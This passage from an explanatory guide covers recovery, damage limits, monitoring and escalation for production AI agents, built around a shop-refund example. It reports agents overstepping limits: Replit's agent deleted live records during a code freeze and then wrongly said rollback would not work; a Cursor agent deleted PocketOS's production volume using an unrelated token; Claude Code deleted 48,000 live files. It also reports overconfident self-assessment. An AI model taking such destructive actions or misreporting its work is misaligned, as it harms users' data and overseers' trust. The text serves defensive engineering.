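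Some providers don't accept keys, and others delete them after a while. The framework must then decide whether to query, wait, retry, compensate, continue with other parts of the task or pass the case to a person. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice in a simulation.

The recovery software keeps a list of every situation that fits the evidence so far and allows an action only if it would be safe in all of them. Suppose a payment provider stores idempotency keys for 24 hours. Resending a refund with its original key is safe the same afternoon, but two days later it could pay the customer twice. Likewise, if the provider reports that no such refund exists, the agent can safely issue a new one only after the provider's guaranteed maximum processing time has passed.

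Stopping immediately completed the task in two of 37 simulated situations. Fixed rules and a planner that calculated several moves ahead each completed it in 28, but the planner needed about 9.5 seconds of computation in total, compared with 0.14 seconds for the rules. In six of the other nine situations, the software handed the case over. In another, the action had succeeded, but no available query could prove it, so the software correctly left the case open.

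Language models did much worse when they had to choose the actions themselves. Zhu and colleagues gave two small open models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, each 29 of the situations. With the evidence in the prompt, the models completed 9 of 58 cases. When the prompt also contained the planner's recommendation, they completed 30. Without the recommendation, the software blocked 317 of the models' 399 proposed actions as unsafe, compared with 123 of 272 when it was included.

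The models could generate only 96 tokens per answer, and stronger models would probably do better. The simulation also gave the software a complete list of the ways the provider might behave, which no real shop has. Still, if a few fixed rules work as well as an elaborate planner, a shop has little reason to let the model decide whether to repeat a payment.

### Sagas

The refund needs only one payment, but many tasks change several systems. Suppose a customer wants to exchange a lamp for a more expensive one. The agent reserves the new lamp, charges the €20 difference and tries to book a courier. If the booking fails permanently, the shop has to undo the first two steps.

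A saga is a sequence of steps, each paired with a compensating action. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this 1980s idea to LLM agents. If step *j* fails, the system runs the compensations for steps *j* − 1 down to 1. Here it refunds the €20 and then releases the lamp. In the opposite order, another customer could buy the lamp before the first had been refunded.

A saga is weaker than a database transaction because it doesn't hide its intermediate states, so other programs can see the reservation and act on it while the exchange is under way. Undoing the completed steps is also not always the right response to a failure. If the agent has paid a refund and the ledger update fails, the shop should retry the update instead of charging the customer to reverse the refund.

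### Who writes the compensation, and when do actions leave?

SagaLLM and three later systems offer this kind of recovery for agents. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adds a log and automatic rollback to existing frameworks. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back outside actions until software has checked the whole task. *Atomix* holds back only the actions that the shop can't undo. In the table, "commit" means the point when the system accepts the whole task as final.

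| System | Who specifies the compensation | When outside actions take effect | What the system guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | mainly the model | immediately, step by step | a return to a consistent state, if the compensations are right and succeed |
| RAC | the developer or the tool's provider, otherwise the model | immediately | an attempt to reverse every logged action that has a known compensation, and a report if one fails |
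| Cordon | nobody in advance, because unreleased actions need none | at commit | full rollback of local changes that it controls, and no outside action before commit |
| Atomix | a programmer, for each tool | immediately if reversible, otherwise at commit | no irreversible action before commit, if the programmer classified it correctly |

Letting the model find the compensation saves work but adds another step that can go wrong. According to Perera and colleagues, SagaLLM relies on the model to choose the compensating tool and supply its inputs, so a mistake by the model could cancel the wrong order. RAC first looks for a compensation in the developer's settings and the tool's MCP description, and uses the model only if it finds none there. If the model finds none either, RAC treats the tool as having no side effects, which is dangerous if the tool sends email.

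Perera and colleagues tested rollback by having an agent book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, and the agent then had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one, and an agent without either in none. With the stronger GPT-5.4, none of the three succeeded in any run. The samples are tiny, and the researchers had repaired the SagaLLM code themselves because the original didn't run. RAC also relied on the model to find the compensations in this test, so the results don't show how well rollback works when a programmer specifies them.

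Cordon avoids most compensation by delaying actions. It makes file changes in a separate copy and puts messages and other outside actions in an outbox. If the task fails its check, Cordon discards both. Chen and colleagues ran 45 workflows that each contained a harmful action, such as sending out a secret the agent had read earlier. Cordon stopped all 45, while adapters modeled on existing defenses stopped 14. These tests support checking a whole task before releasing anything, but they don't cover lost replies.

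If Cordon crashes while running commands, it requests manual review. If it may already have sent a message before the crash, it doesn't resend it without evidence that the first attempt failed.

*Atomix* tested whether systems hold back emails that should never go out because the rest of the task fails. A saga system sent 400 of 500 such emails, since it acts immediately and cannot undo a sent email. A system that restored checkpoints and retried sent 200. Atomix sent none, and it still delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. With the email tool deliberately placed in the wrong class, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 emails it should have held back, so a single wrong label can remove most of the protection.

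For recovery alone, *Atomix* shows no clear advantage over restoring checkpoints. In customer-service tasks where 30% of tool calls failed, it reports clean success in 17 of 30 tasks (57%), compared with 16 of 30 (53%) for checkpoints and at most 7% for the other methods.

When the system holds an action back, the agent gets only a notice that the action is in the queue. If a later step needs the provider's payment reference, it has to wait until after the commit. The request can also time out when the system sends it, so Cordon gives each action in its outbox an idempotency key, and Atomix's adapters supply keys too. Neither system can make two irreversible actions succeed or fail together. If a transaction has to send a payment to one company and an order to another, the payment may go through and the order may fail. Preventing that would require both companies to support a shared commit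 procedure, which ordinary web services do not.

### What recovery can't undo

Once the agent has told a customer that the refund is on its way, the shop can't take the message back and can only send a correction. The refund agent should therefore write to the customer last, after the provider has confirmed the payment.

A compensating action can fail like any other. The customer's bank may refuse the €45 charge, or the charge may time out, leaving the shop unsure whether it has reversed the refund. Compensations therefore need their own keys and saved entries. Zhu and colleagues treat a timeout during compensation as a new unknown outcome, never as a completed rollback.

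Even a successful compensation may come too late. The customer may have spent the money, the courier may have left with the lamp, or the accountants may have closed the month. *Atomix* accepts that outsiders can see a reversible action before the system reverses it. Li counts a second charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer has paid twice until the refund arrives.

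When neither a query nor a key can establish what happened, an employee has to take over. The framework should give them the exact request and its key, what the provider has confirmed, what is still unknown and which next steps are safe. An employee who has only the agent's summary, which may well report success, could easily pay the refund a second time.

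## How can the damage from a wrong action be limited?

Idempotency keys and saved decisions help when an agent has chosen the right action. An agent can also carry out the wrong action without any technical fault, and the damage then depends largely on what the surrounding systems allow. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* by Cyera, which sells security software, counts 188 cases of agents causing damage with no attacker involved. The count doesn't measure how often agents cause damage. Individual incidents are more useful because they show how one bad choice led to a large loss.

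### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, which also hosted the app and its database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything. Gizmodo reports that the agent detected what looked like an empty database and ran an unauthorized command that deleted live records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

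The model ran a destructive command despite an instruction to freeze changes. The freeze was only text in a conversation, so no software enforced it. The command reached live records because Replit did not yet automatically separate the development database from the production one, which real users depend on. This lack of separation was a dormant fault until the agent's command activated it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a post reproduced by NDTV, and announced automatic separation of the two databases.

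The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data anyway, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin accused the agent of lying, but it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, according to his own site, SaaStr. A model without that documentation can easily produce a false answer. A Fast Company article, excerpted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, instead credits Replit with the recovery and says that the episode was not a catastrophic software failure. By October 2025, Replit was keeping deleted databases for seven days, according to product notes by Palmer (2025).

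### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, described how the company lost its production database in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. The deletion removed the production database in nine seconds.

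When asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence, as is any agent's report on itself. The token's permissions are easier to establish. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes.

Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Abdelwahab, confirms that the API deleted volumes immediately with no way to undo it, while a deletion made in Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Railway had documented the difference. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

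Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access, but Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, though he concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious. These tokens restrict where a program can act, but Crane also wanted to restrict which operations it can perform there. A token created for managing domains in the production environment might therefore still have been able to delete the production volume.

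They also disagree about the backups. Crane believed they had disappeared with the volume and restored a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate copies for disasters. Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, and Crane announced this on April 27, according to Tom's Hardware. By then, rental companies had spent a Saturday serving customers whose bookings they couldn't see.

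### 48,000 files, September 2026

The account of the third incident comes from a developer's Reddit post, since deleted, so the details are less certain. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) gives a full account in Ukrainian, based on a report by TechRadar. The developer told Claude Code to copy the necessary files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone.

TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a session in which Claude Code did ten of eleven tasks well but deleted a developer's live files during the last. That task was to rebuild a test copy containing 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to another location, in this case the live files. While cleaning up, Claude Code treated the junctions as ordinary folders and deleted the files they pointed to. In 103 seconds it removed about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 were supposed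 to go and the other 48,218 were live.

The project's version history was on the same computer, and the agent destroyed the file contents stored there too. The history still listed thousands of file names, but the developer could not restore the files from it and had no remote copy.

| | Replit | PocketOS | 48,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's wrong choice | ran a destructive command during a freeze | deleted a volume to fix a credential problem | deleted through junctions without checking where they led |
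| Why it reached live data | no enforced separation of databases | the token covered the whole account | the test copy pointed to live files |
| Backups | worked, although the agent said otherwise | looked deleted, but the provider had others | on the same computer |
| Data recovered | yes | yes, within about three days | no recovery reported |

### Who was to blame?

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, but *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that many people online blamed Crane. Reddit users likewise criticized the developer who had no remote copy. As with the €90 refund, whom people blame depends on which link in the chain they think someone should have fixed.

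A company that wants to limit damage can focus on the links it can reliably change, without settling that argument. The model's choices are hard to change reliably. Crane was using what was then Anthropic's flagship model, and both the project rules and Cursor's own instructions told it not to run destructive commands. Crane concluded that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing". A restricted token, a delayed deletion or a remote backup works the same way whatever text the model produces.

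Later incidents support this. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that in November Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. The professor got them back because Dropbox kept earlier versions that Claude could not reach.

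### Least privilege and separate environments

Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the permissions its task requires. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, traces this principle to Saltzer and Schroeder's classic list of security principles. The list also includes checking every access and refusing access unless a rule allows it.

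The refund agent needs to read orders and returns and to request refunds, but it doesn't need the payment provider's access key. A small refund service can hold the key and accept only a return number and an amount. The agent then can't send money to an arbitrary account, even if a prompt injection causes it to try. This works only if the agent can't access another key, so the shop should also search the agent's files and settings for forgotten credentials.

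Test and production systems need different credentials, and each system should reject the other's. A folder called "test" offers no protection if the agent's user account can also delete the live files. The shop can check the separation by trying to delete a dummy production record with the test credentials, which should fail.

A code freeze can work the same way. If the platform withdraws the agent's write permission during the freeze, a delete command will fail even if the agent misunderstands the situation.

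Tallam proposes that when one agent delegates work to another, the second agent should have only the permissions common to every step in the chain. Suppose the refund agent asks a second agent to summarize customers' emails and gives it read access only. A hidden instruction in an email might make the second agent request a payment, but the request would fail even though the first agent is allowed to make payments.

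### Limits on amount and rate

The refund agent must be able to pay refunds, so permissions alone can't stop it from paying wrong ones. Limits on the amount and rate of refunds cap the loss. If the refund service allows at most €100 per refund and 50 refunds an hour, the agent can pay out no more than €5,000 an hour, whatever the model does. The shop can calculate this maximum without knowing the model's error rate.

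The total loss also depends on how long the problem lasts. If a fault starts at 6 p.m. and staff notice it at 8 a.m., the hourly limit allows a loss of 14 × €5,000 = €70,000. Adding a daily limit of €10,000 would cap the loss at €20,000, because the night spans two calendar days.

The limit has to be implemented carefully:

- If the counter resets on the hour, the agent can pay 50 refunds at 9:59 and another 50 at 10:00, or €10,000 in two minutes. Counting the refunds in the past 60 minutes prevents this.
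- If ten copies of the agent each have their own counter, the real limit is €50,000 an hour. They need a shared one.
- The service should count a payment before sending it and keep counting it after a timeout, because the money may have moved.
- An agent can split a €300 refund into three payments of €100, so the shop also needs a limit per order.

Limits also help with deletions. The cleanup task in September needed to remove about 7,300 files. If the computer had stopped the agent after 8,000 deletions, more than 40,000 of the 48,218 live files would have survived.

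### Delays, dry runs and backups

Delayed deletion hides data and erases it only after a waiting period. Railway now applies its 48-hour delay to deletions through the API too. The delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so at a company that closes for the weekend, the 48 hours would have run out before anyone returned. The agent must also be unable to shorten the delay or empty the trash.

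A delay protects only against the operations it covers. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer who had deleted data with a command inside the database asked for the same kind of rescue as PocketOS. Staff replied that the situations were very different because Railway's safeguard covered the deletion of a whole volume. To the hosting provider, a destructive database command looks like normal use.

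A dry run lists what an action would change without changing it. Railway similarly lists infrastructure changes, which take effect only after someone has seen the list and deployed them. For the September cleanup, a dry run that followed the junctions would have listed about 55,550 files instead of 7,300. Ordinary software could have compared the two numbers and stopped the cleanup. The agent shouldn't be the only one to read the list, since it might misread that too.

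Backups belong in a separate account that the agent has no credentials for. The less often the company makes them, the more data it can lose. With a nightly backup, a deletion at 5 p.m. destroys most of a day's work. Staff also need to practice restoring the data, since an untested backup may not work. None of these measures can bring back money, so for payments the company has to rely mainly on the limits.

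### The Simplex pattern

Control engineers faced a similar problem with software that performed well but was too complex to verify. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues developed an arrangement called Simplex, in which a complex controller normally runs the machine and a simple, verified controller serves as a backup. A monitor tracks whether the machine is in a state from which the simple controller can still keep it safe. If the complex controller is about to take the machine out of that set of states, the monitor switches control to the simple one.

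The machine's safety then depends only on the monitor and the simple controller, provided their model of the machine is right. Engineers can use the complex controller, whatever its faults, and get its better performance most of the time without having to prove anything about it.

In the shop, the LLM is the complex controller. The monitor can be a few lines of code in the refund service. Let *L* be the amount paid in the past hour, *a* the proposed refund and *B* the hourly budget. The monitor allows the payment only if *L* + *a* ≤ *B*. If the total starts within the budget, each allowed payment keeps it there, so no sequence of proposals can exceed *B*. The simple controller might queue the case for staff or refund the price of the items the warehouse has recorded as returned.

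A physical machine usually drifts toward danger, which gives its monitor time to react. An agent can erase a database with a single tool call, so its monitor has to check every action before it happens. A safe fallback is often easier to find for an agent, though, because a task such as a refund can usually wait until morning, whereas an aircraft can't stop in midair. Stopping is less safe halfway through a task, for example when the agent has charged a customer for an exchange but not yet booked the courier.

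### Rules checked at run time

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) applies a similar division of labor to LLM agents. It introduces a small language for writing rules that software checks while an agent runs. Each rule names a triggering event, the conditions to check and the response. In one example, the software pauses before any money transfer to someone who isn't a family member and asks the user to confirm.

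The software checks rules before an action, after its result arrives and when the agent tries to finish. It can stop the agent, ask a person, carry out a predefined action or tell the model to reconsider. Telling the model to reconsider is the weakest response, because it returns the decision to the component that caused the problem.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested AgentSpec on a coding agent with 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code for 422 of them, and AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of those. In 58 of the unflagged cases, the agent's code did not contain the flaw that the instruction had asked for. Excluding those, the rules caught 333 of 364, or 91%. Human reviewers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless, so about one alarm in six was unnecessary.

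Coverage was uneven, and the rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs with a side-channel vulnerability, a flaw that leaks secrets indirectly, for example through timing. The researchers had also written the rules from the dataset's descriptions of the risks, so the results show that rules can stop dangers someone has already described but give little indication of how rules would handle new ones.

The rules stopped a simulated household robot from carrying out any of the hazardous tasks in ten categories. Without them, the robot carried out up to 79% of the tasks in a category. One rule, which allowed pouring liquid only onto approved objects such as houseplants, covered 96 of the 250 risky tasks. With the rules, success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

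Checking the rules' conditions took one to three milliseconds, while runs averaged 10 to 25 seconds. Writing the rules takes more work. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote them, they caught 87% of the risky code in new cases. Some of its rules recognized only the sensitive files named in its examples. Another banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant.

Rules that look for dangerous text can easily miss dangerous actions. A rule against the file-deletion command "rm" would not have stopped the PocketOS agent, which deleted the volume through a web request. AgentSpec also misses any action that bypasses the agent framework. The most important rules therefore belong in the service that carries out the action, because every request must reach it, whichever command or program sent it.

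### Permitted actions that are wrong

The €90 refund for one €45 lamp passes every limit in the example. A rule based on the warehouse's records would stop it, but someone has to think of that rule first.

Small errors can also add up without reaching any limit. If the agent handles 400 refunds a day and overpays 2% of them by €45 each, the shop loses €360 a day, or about €131,000 a year. The hourly limit contains sudden large losses, but not gradual ones like these.

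Sometimes each action is acceptable and only the combination is harmful. An agent may be allowed to read confidential customer records and to email suppliers, but it shouldn't email the records to a supplier. Tallam argues that most existing authorization software can't express this rule because it judges each request separately. Tallam's design keeps a record of the session, so an agent that has read confidential data can lose permission to send anything outside the company. In a partial implementation, each decision took only microseconds, but Tallam has not yet tested the full design with working agents.

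Such rules also block harmless actions. After reading one confidential record, the agent couldn't email a supplier to ask about delivery times. Software that tried to distinguish harmless emails from ones that leak confidential data would have to judge each email's content, and it could get that wrong.

### What tight limits cost

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026) measured the effect of blocking actions that software rates as hard to undo. For each proposed change, the software searches a handwritten catalog for a sequence of actions that would reverse it. It scores each step from 0 to 1 and blocks the change if the lowest score is below 0.8. The study tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company.

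Blocking raised the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. It helped four of the weaker models on airline tasks, where Llama-3.1-8B improved from 0.29 to 0.47. In retail, five of the six models did worse. gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21, probably because customers often request actions that are hard to reverse. Stronger models generally lost more, since more of the actions that POLAR blocked would have been correct. Kang and colleagues caution that task scores don't measure prevented harm, so a lower score might still be worth accepting.

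The shop can compare the staff time a higher limit would save with the larger loss it would allow. Suppose 40 of its 400 daily refunds exceed €100 and go to staff, who spend five minutes on each. That takes 3 hours and 20 minutes a day. If only ten refunds exceed €200, raising the limit to that amount saves two and a half hours a day but doubles the maximum loss to €10,000 an hour.

The rate limit has a similar drawback. If 80 customers an hour request refunds after Christmas, a limit of 50 an hour leaves 30 more waiting every hour. Staff could raise the limit for that week, but the agent should not have permission to. If limits are set far below normal demand, employees who constantly run into them will also look for ways around them. The token used to delete PocketOS's database had far more access than its task required, and Abdelwahab says that creating such a token was "the path of least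 resistance".

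## When should an agent do less, or hand the case to a person?

A tighter refund limit prevents larger losses but also blocks some correct refunds. The shop can ease this conflict by adjusting how much the agent may do as conditions change. For example, when the payment provider is down, the agent can still answer questions about orders. Engineers call this graceful degradation, which means giving a reduced but acceptable service when full service is impossible.

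### Five levels of service

The shop might define these levels for refunds:

| Level | What happens to a request | When the shop uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | the agent decides and pays, within the limits | normal operation |
| Draft for approval | the agent prepares the refund and an employee releases it | checks reject unusually many refunds, or the model has just changed |
| Read-only answers | the agent explains the policy and the state of the order but can't pay | the payment provider is down |
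| Fixed-rule form | the customer selects the items, and a conventional program refunds those the warehouse has received | the model is unavailable |
| Staff queue | software stores the request and tells the customer when to expect an answer | the order or warehouse records are unavailable |

The shop can skip levels, because the right one depends on what has failed. During an outage at the model provider, the form can still refund simple returns. *Less Is More* (2026) describes a similar fallback in a mobile word game, where templates supply the hints whenever the LLM fails, so people can play even if the model never gives a usable answer.

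Software should make the switch when an agent needs to do less, because the switch is urgent and easy to reverse. An outage is easy to detect, for example when a circuit breaker opens. To detect wrong refund amounts, the software can count the proposed refunds that disagree with the warehouse's list of returned items. Suppose 1% normally disagree, and the software raises an alarm when a batch of 100 contains five or more disagreements. This will happen by chance in about one batch in 290, which at 400 refunds a day is one false alarm about every ten weeks. If the rate jumps to 10%, a batch has a 98% chance of triggering the alarm.

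The system can also move back up automatically after an outage, once trial calls have succeeded for long enough that it won't keep switching back and forth. After a series of wrong refunds, someone has to fix the cause and show that the fix works. The draft level provides some of this evidence, because employees correct the drafts they find wrong. About 300 drafts in a row without an error would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, if employees would have noticed any errors.

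The lower levels need enough staff. With 400 requests a day, approving drafts at three minutes each takes 20 hours, and handling the requests from the queue at five minutes each takes 33 hours. A shop with two people on refunds could do neither, so it would need to handle the simple cases with the form.

AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* argues that rarely used alternatives often make an outage worse. Around 2001, Amazon's web servers read shipping speeds from a local cache and queried a supply-chain database directly if the cache failed. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. The extra queries locked up the database, which took down the whole website and stopped every fulfillment center. Without the fallback, customers would only have missed the shipping speeds.

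AWS advises using unavoidable fallbacks constantly. The shop could send a random 2% of customers to the form every day, so that staff find out if the form is broken before they need it.

### Why a failing agent rarely triggers the move

Classical systems can often switch to a lower level automatically because a failing component reports an error or stops responding. An agent that misreads partial returns reports success each time, so it stays at full automation unless something else reveals the errors. Comparison with the warehouse's list reveals wrong quantities, but many other decisions have no such record to check against.

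Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described a similar problem in industrial control rooms. An automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore thought that graceful degradation was a poor aim for computers and wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". The shop can have both graceful degradation and obvious failure if every move to a lower level alerts the staff and changes what the customer sees.

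A silent switch to a weaker model is the kind of degradation Bainbridge warned about. Vinay reports that such switches make answers less correct without triggering alerts, and that users notice the decline well before monitoring systems detect it.

### Switching to another model

Failover means sending requests to a backup when the primary system fails. Salesforce, which sells the agent platform Agentforce, describes its failover in *When LLMs Go Down, Ensure Your Agents Stay Up* and reports one or two LLM outages a quarter. When a request to an OpenAI model returns certain error codes, the software sends it to the same model on Microsoft's Azure service. If at least 40% of requests fail within 60 seconds, all traffic goes to Azure, and it returns to OpenAI after 20 minutes if OpenAI has recovered.

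If the model hasn't replied after a set time, Salesforce's software also sends a second request and uses whichever answer arrives first. The second request is safe for a refund agent because no money moves until the framework executes the model's answer.

Salesforce reports 99.99% availability, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. That figure doesn't measure whether the answers are right. Salesforce also tracks signs that a model is getting worse, but the triggers it lists are error codes and delays, and a wrong refund amount causes neither.

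If the backup uses the same model, the agent will behave much as before, including making the same systematic errors. A different provider's model would also protect the shop if the first provider withdrew its model everywhere, but the replacement may respond very differently to the same prompt.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, measured one such difference. They gave eight models decisions such as loan approvals, told them how accurate a simple prediction rule was in each situation, and asked whether to act or hand the case to a person. For each model, they estimated the rule accuracy at which it would hand over half of its cases, which was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For two models, the threshold was above 100%, so they would hand over most cases even if the rule were always right. If the shop's main model were GPT-5-nano and its backup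 GPT-5-mini, an outage of the main model would leave the shop with an agent that hands over far fewer cases.

Prompts add to the problem because developers adjust them to one model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes the prompt and model as coupled, so a fair test of a new model needs a prompt adapted to it. In *Prompt Migration* (2025), one company's prompts grew from a few lines to a page when the company moved to newer models.

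A higher average score doesn't make it safe to switch models either. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) compared successive versions of commercial models and found that performance got reliably worse on up to 8.3% of test items even when the overall score rose. Few developers would notice these losses. According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), when a model was withdrawn, developers of open-source applications mostly changed the model's name in the code without running tests that would reveal them.

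A backup model therefore needs its own prompt and tests, and a regular share of ordinary cases. Until it has a track record, the shop can run it at the draft level. The switch can also happen during a refund, so the framework needs the saved payment requests described earlier to stop the backup model from paying the refund again.

### Six ways to rely on a model less

Levels of service apply to all cases at once, but the shop can also adjust its reliance on the model for one kind of case or one step. Samani and Atkeson distinguish six ways of doing this. Each works only if the system has something else to rely on:

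| Dimension | What the system decides | Refund example | What the shop needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | whether the LLM or another source does the job | a conventional program calculates the amount | another source |
| Influence | how much weight the LLM's output gets | an LLM judge's score counts for less after it has made errors | other information to combine with it |
| Invocation | when to ask the LLM | the framework asks only if no fixed rule covers the case | a way to continue without asking |
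| Oversight | whether to check the output before using it | an employee approves refunds above €100 | a way to check |
| Persistence | whether an output already in use stays in use | the framework drops the agent's plan for an exchange when the courier refuses the booking | a way to continue without it |
| Latitude | which options the LLM may choose from | the agent can look up orders but can't pay | software that enforces the limit |

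Samani and Atkeson recommend estimating the model's reliability from its record and adjusting these settings as the record grows. The studies they review come mostly from laboratory optimization and robotics. In one, the CALIPER system tested an LLM's advice against measurements during the run. It did as well as always using the advice when the advice was good, and better when it was bad. This is encouraging, but an agent handling refunds rarely gets such quick and exact measurements.

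Changing how much the shop relies on the agent also changes what the shop can learn, because it sees the outcome of an output only if it uses or checks that output. If the shop stops checking full returns because the agent handles them well, it won't notice if the agent gets worse. If it sends all partial returns to staff, it won't notice when a new model can handle them. The shop should therefore keep checking a random sample of the automated cases, and have the agent draft responses to some of the cases that go to staff, without using those drafts.

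### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

In selective automation, the agent completes the cases it is likely to get right and escalates the rest to a person. Suppose the agent would get 400 of 10,000 cases wrong, and the 1,000 cases it is least confident about contain 280 of those errors. If staff take over those 1,000, the other 9,000 contain 120 errors, an error rate of 1.3% instead of 4%. At three minutes per case, the review takes 50 hours.

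Reviewers also make mistakes. If they miss a fifth of the 280 errors, 56 more remain, which makes 176 in all. The review still catches far more errors than spending the same 50 hours on 1,000 random cases, which would contain only about 40.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju give a rule for deciding which cases to escalate. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is right, *c*ᵣ the cost of a review and *c*ₑ the cost of an error. Letting the agent act costs (1 − *p*)*c*ₑ on average, so a review is cheaper whenever

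*p* < 1 − *c*ᵣ/*c*ₑ.

If a review costs €2 and a wrong refund costs €45, the shop should escalate every case with *p* below 95.6%. This threshold assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only 80% of errors, each review prevents less loss, and the threshold drops to 1 − 2/(0.8 × 45), or 94.4%.

Less reliable reviewers thus justify fewer reviews when the aim is to minimize cost, but more reviews when the aim is a fixed level of reliability. *READY or Not* (2026) calculated how many cases enterprise agents would have to escalate to reach various targets. When the reviewers' assumed success rate fell from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases under review rose by 23 percentage points. In 311 of 496 combinations of system and target, the only policy left was to escalate every case.

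Agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of review. Wang and colleagues cite two systems from the same study whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one had to escalate 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. The second probably escalated fewer because it was better at ranking its cases by risk.

### Can agents tell when they are wrong?

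Selective automation depends on discrimination, the probability that an agent is more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure. The table shows how many of the 400 errors would be among the 1,000 cases in which the agent is least confident, if the confidence scores for successes and failures followed two bell curves of equal width.

| Discrimination | Errors in the 1,000 escalated cases | Error rate in the other 9,000 |
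|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (chance) | 40 | 4.0% |
| 0.60 | about 70 | 3.7% |
| 0.74 | about 130 | 3.0% |
| 0.92 | 280 | 1.3% |

The example with 280 errors is therefore optimistic. GPT-5.5 had the highest discrimination of the agents listed earlier, at only 0.74. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that discrimination had generally improved in newer models on customer-service tasks but not on GAIA's open-ended questions, where some of the latest models were worse than older ones.

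In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), coding agents were poor at judging whether their patches were correct. Three models from late 2025 and early 2026 attempted 100 difficult repairs, and a second copy of each model then estimated the chance that its patch was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated 73% on average, but only 35% of its patches were correct. Discrimination, which measures how well the estimates separated correct patches from incorrect ones, ranged from 0.51 to 0.58. It tended to be slightly better when the models made their estimates before the work began (0.53 to 0.64), possibly because seeing a plausible patch raises confidence even when the patch is wrong, but the differences could be due to chance.

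Telling the second copy to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence. But GPT's estimates fell by the same amount for good and bad patches, so the ranking did not improve.

Results elsewhere vary widely. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), eight models judged their own work as embodied agents, with discrimination ranging from 0.53 to 0.93. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the number of steps taken so far alone.

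Training can help an agent predict when it will fail. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for stating confidence that matched the outcome of its task. Discrimination between success and failure rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three simulated environments, but in two of them a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output did better. The trained agent mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

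A shop can get much of that benefit without asking the model. It can send partial returns to staff by a fixed rule, and it can also escalate cases where two runs propose different amounts or the warehouse's list doesn't match the draft.

The shop also shouldn't put an agent's stated confidence directly into the cost formula. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that these scores can help rank cases but can't be used as probabilities until someone recalibrates them. If 85% of past refunds with a stated confidence of 95% were right, the shop should use 85%. Recalibration corrects the probabilities but can't improve a poor ranking.

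### Knowing and stopping

An agent may recognize a problem and carry on anyway. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running GPT-5.5 a set of 64 tasks that it could not properly complete, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 tasks, but stopped properly and gave the right reason in only 26.

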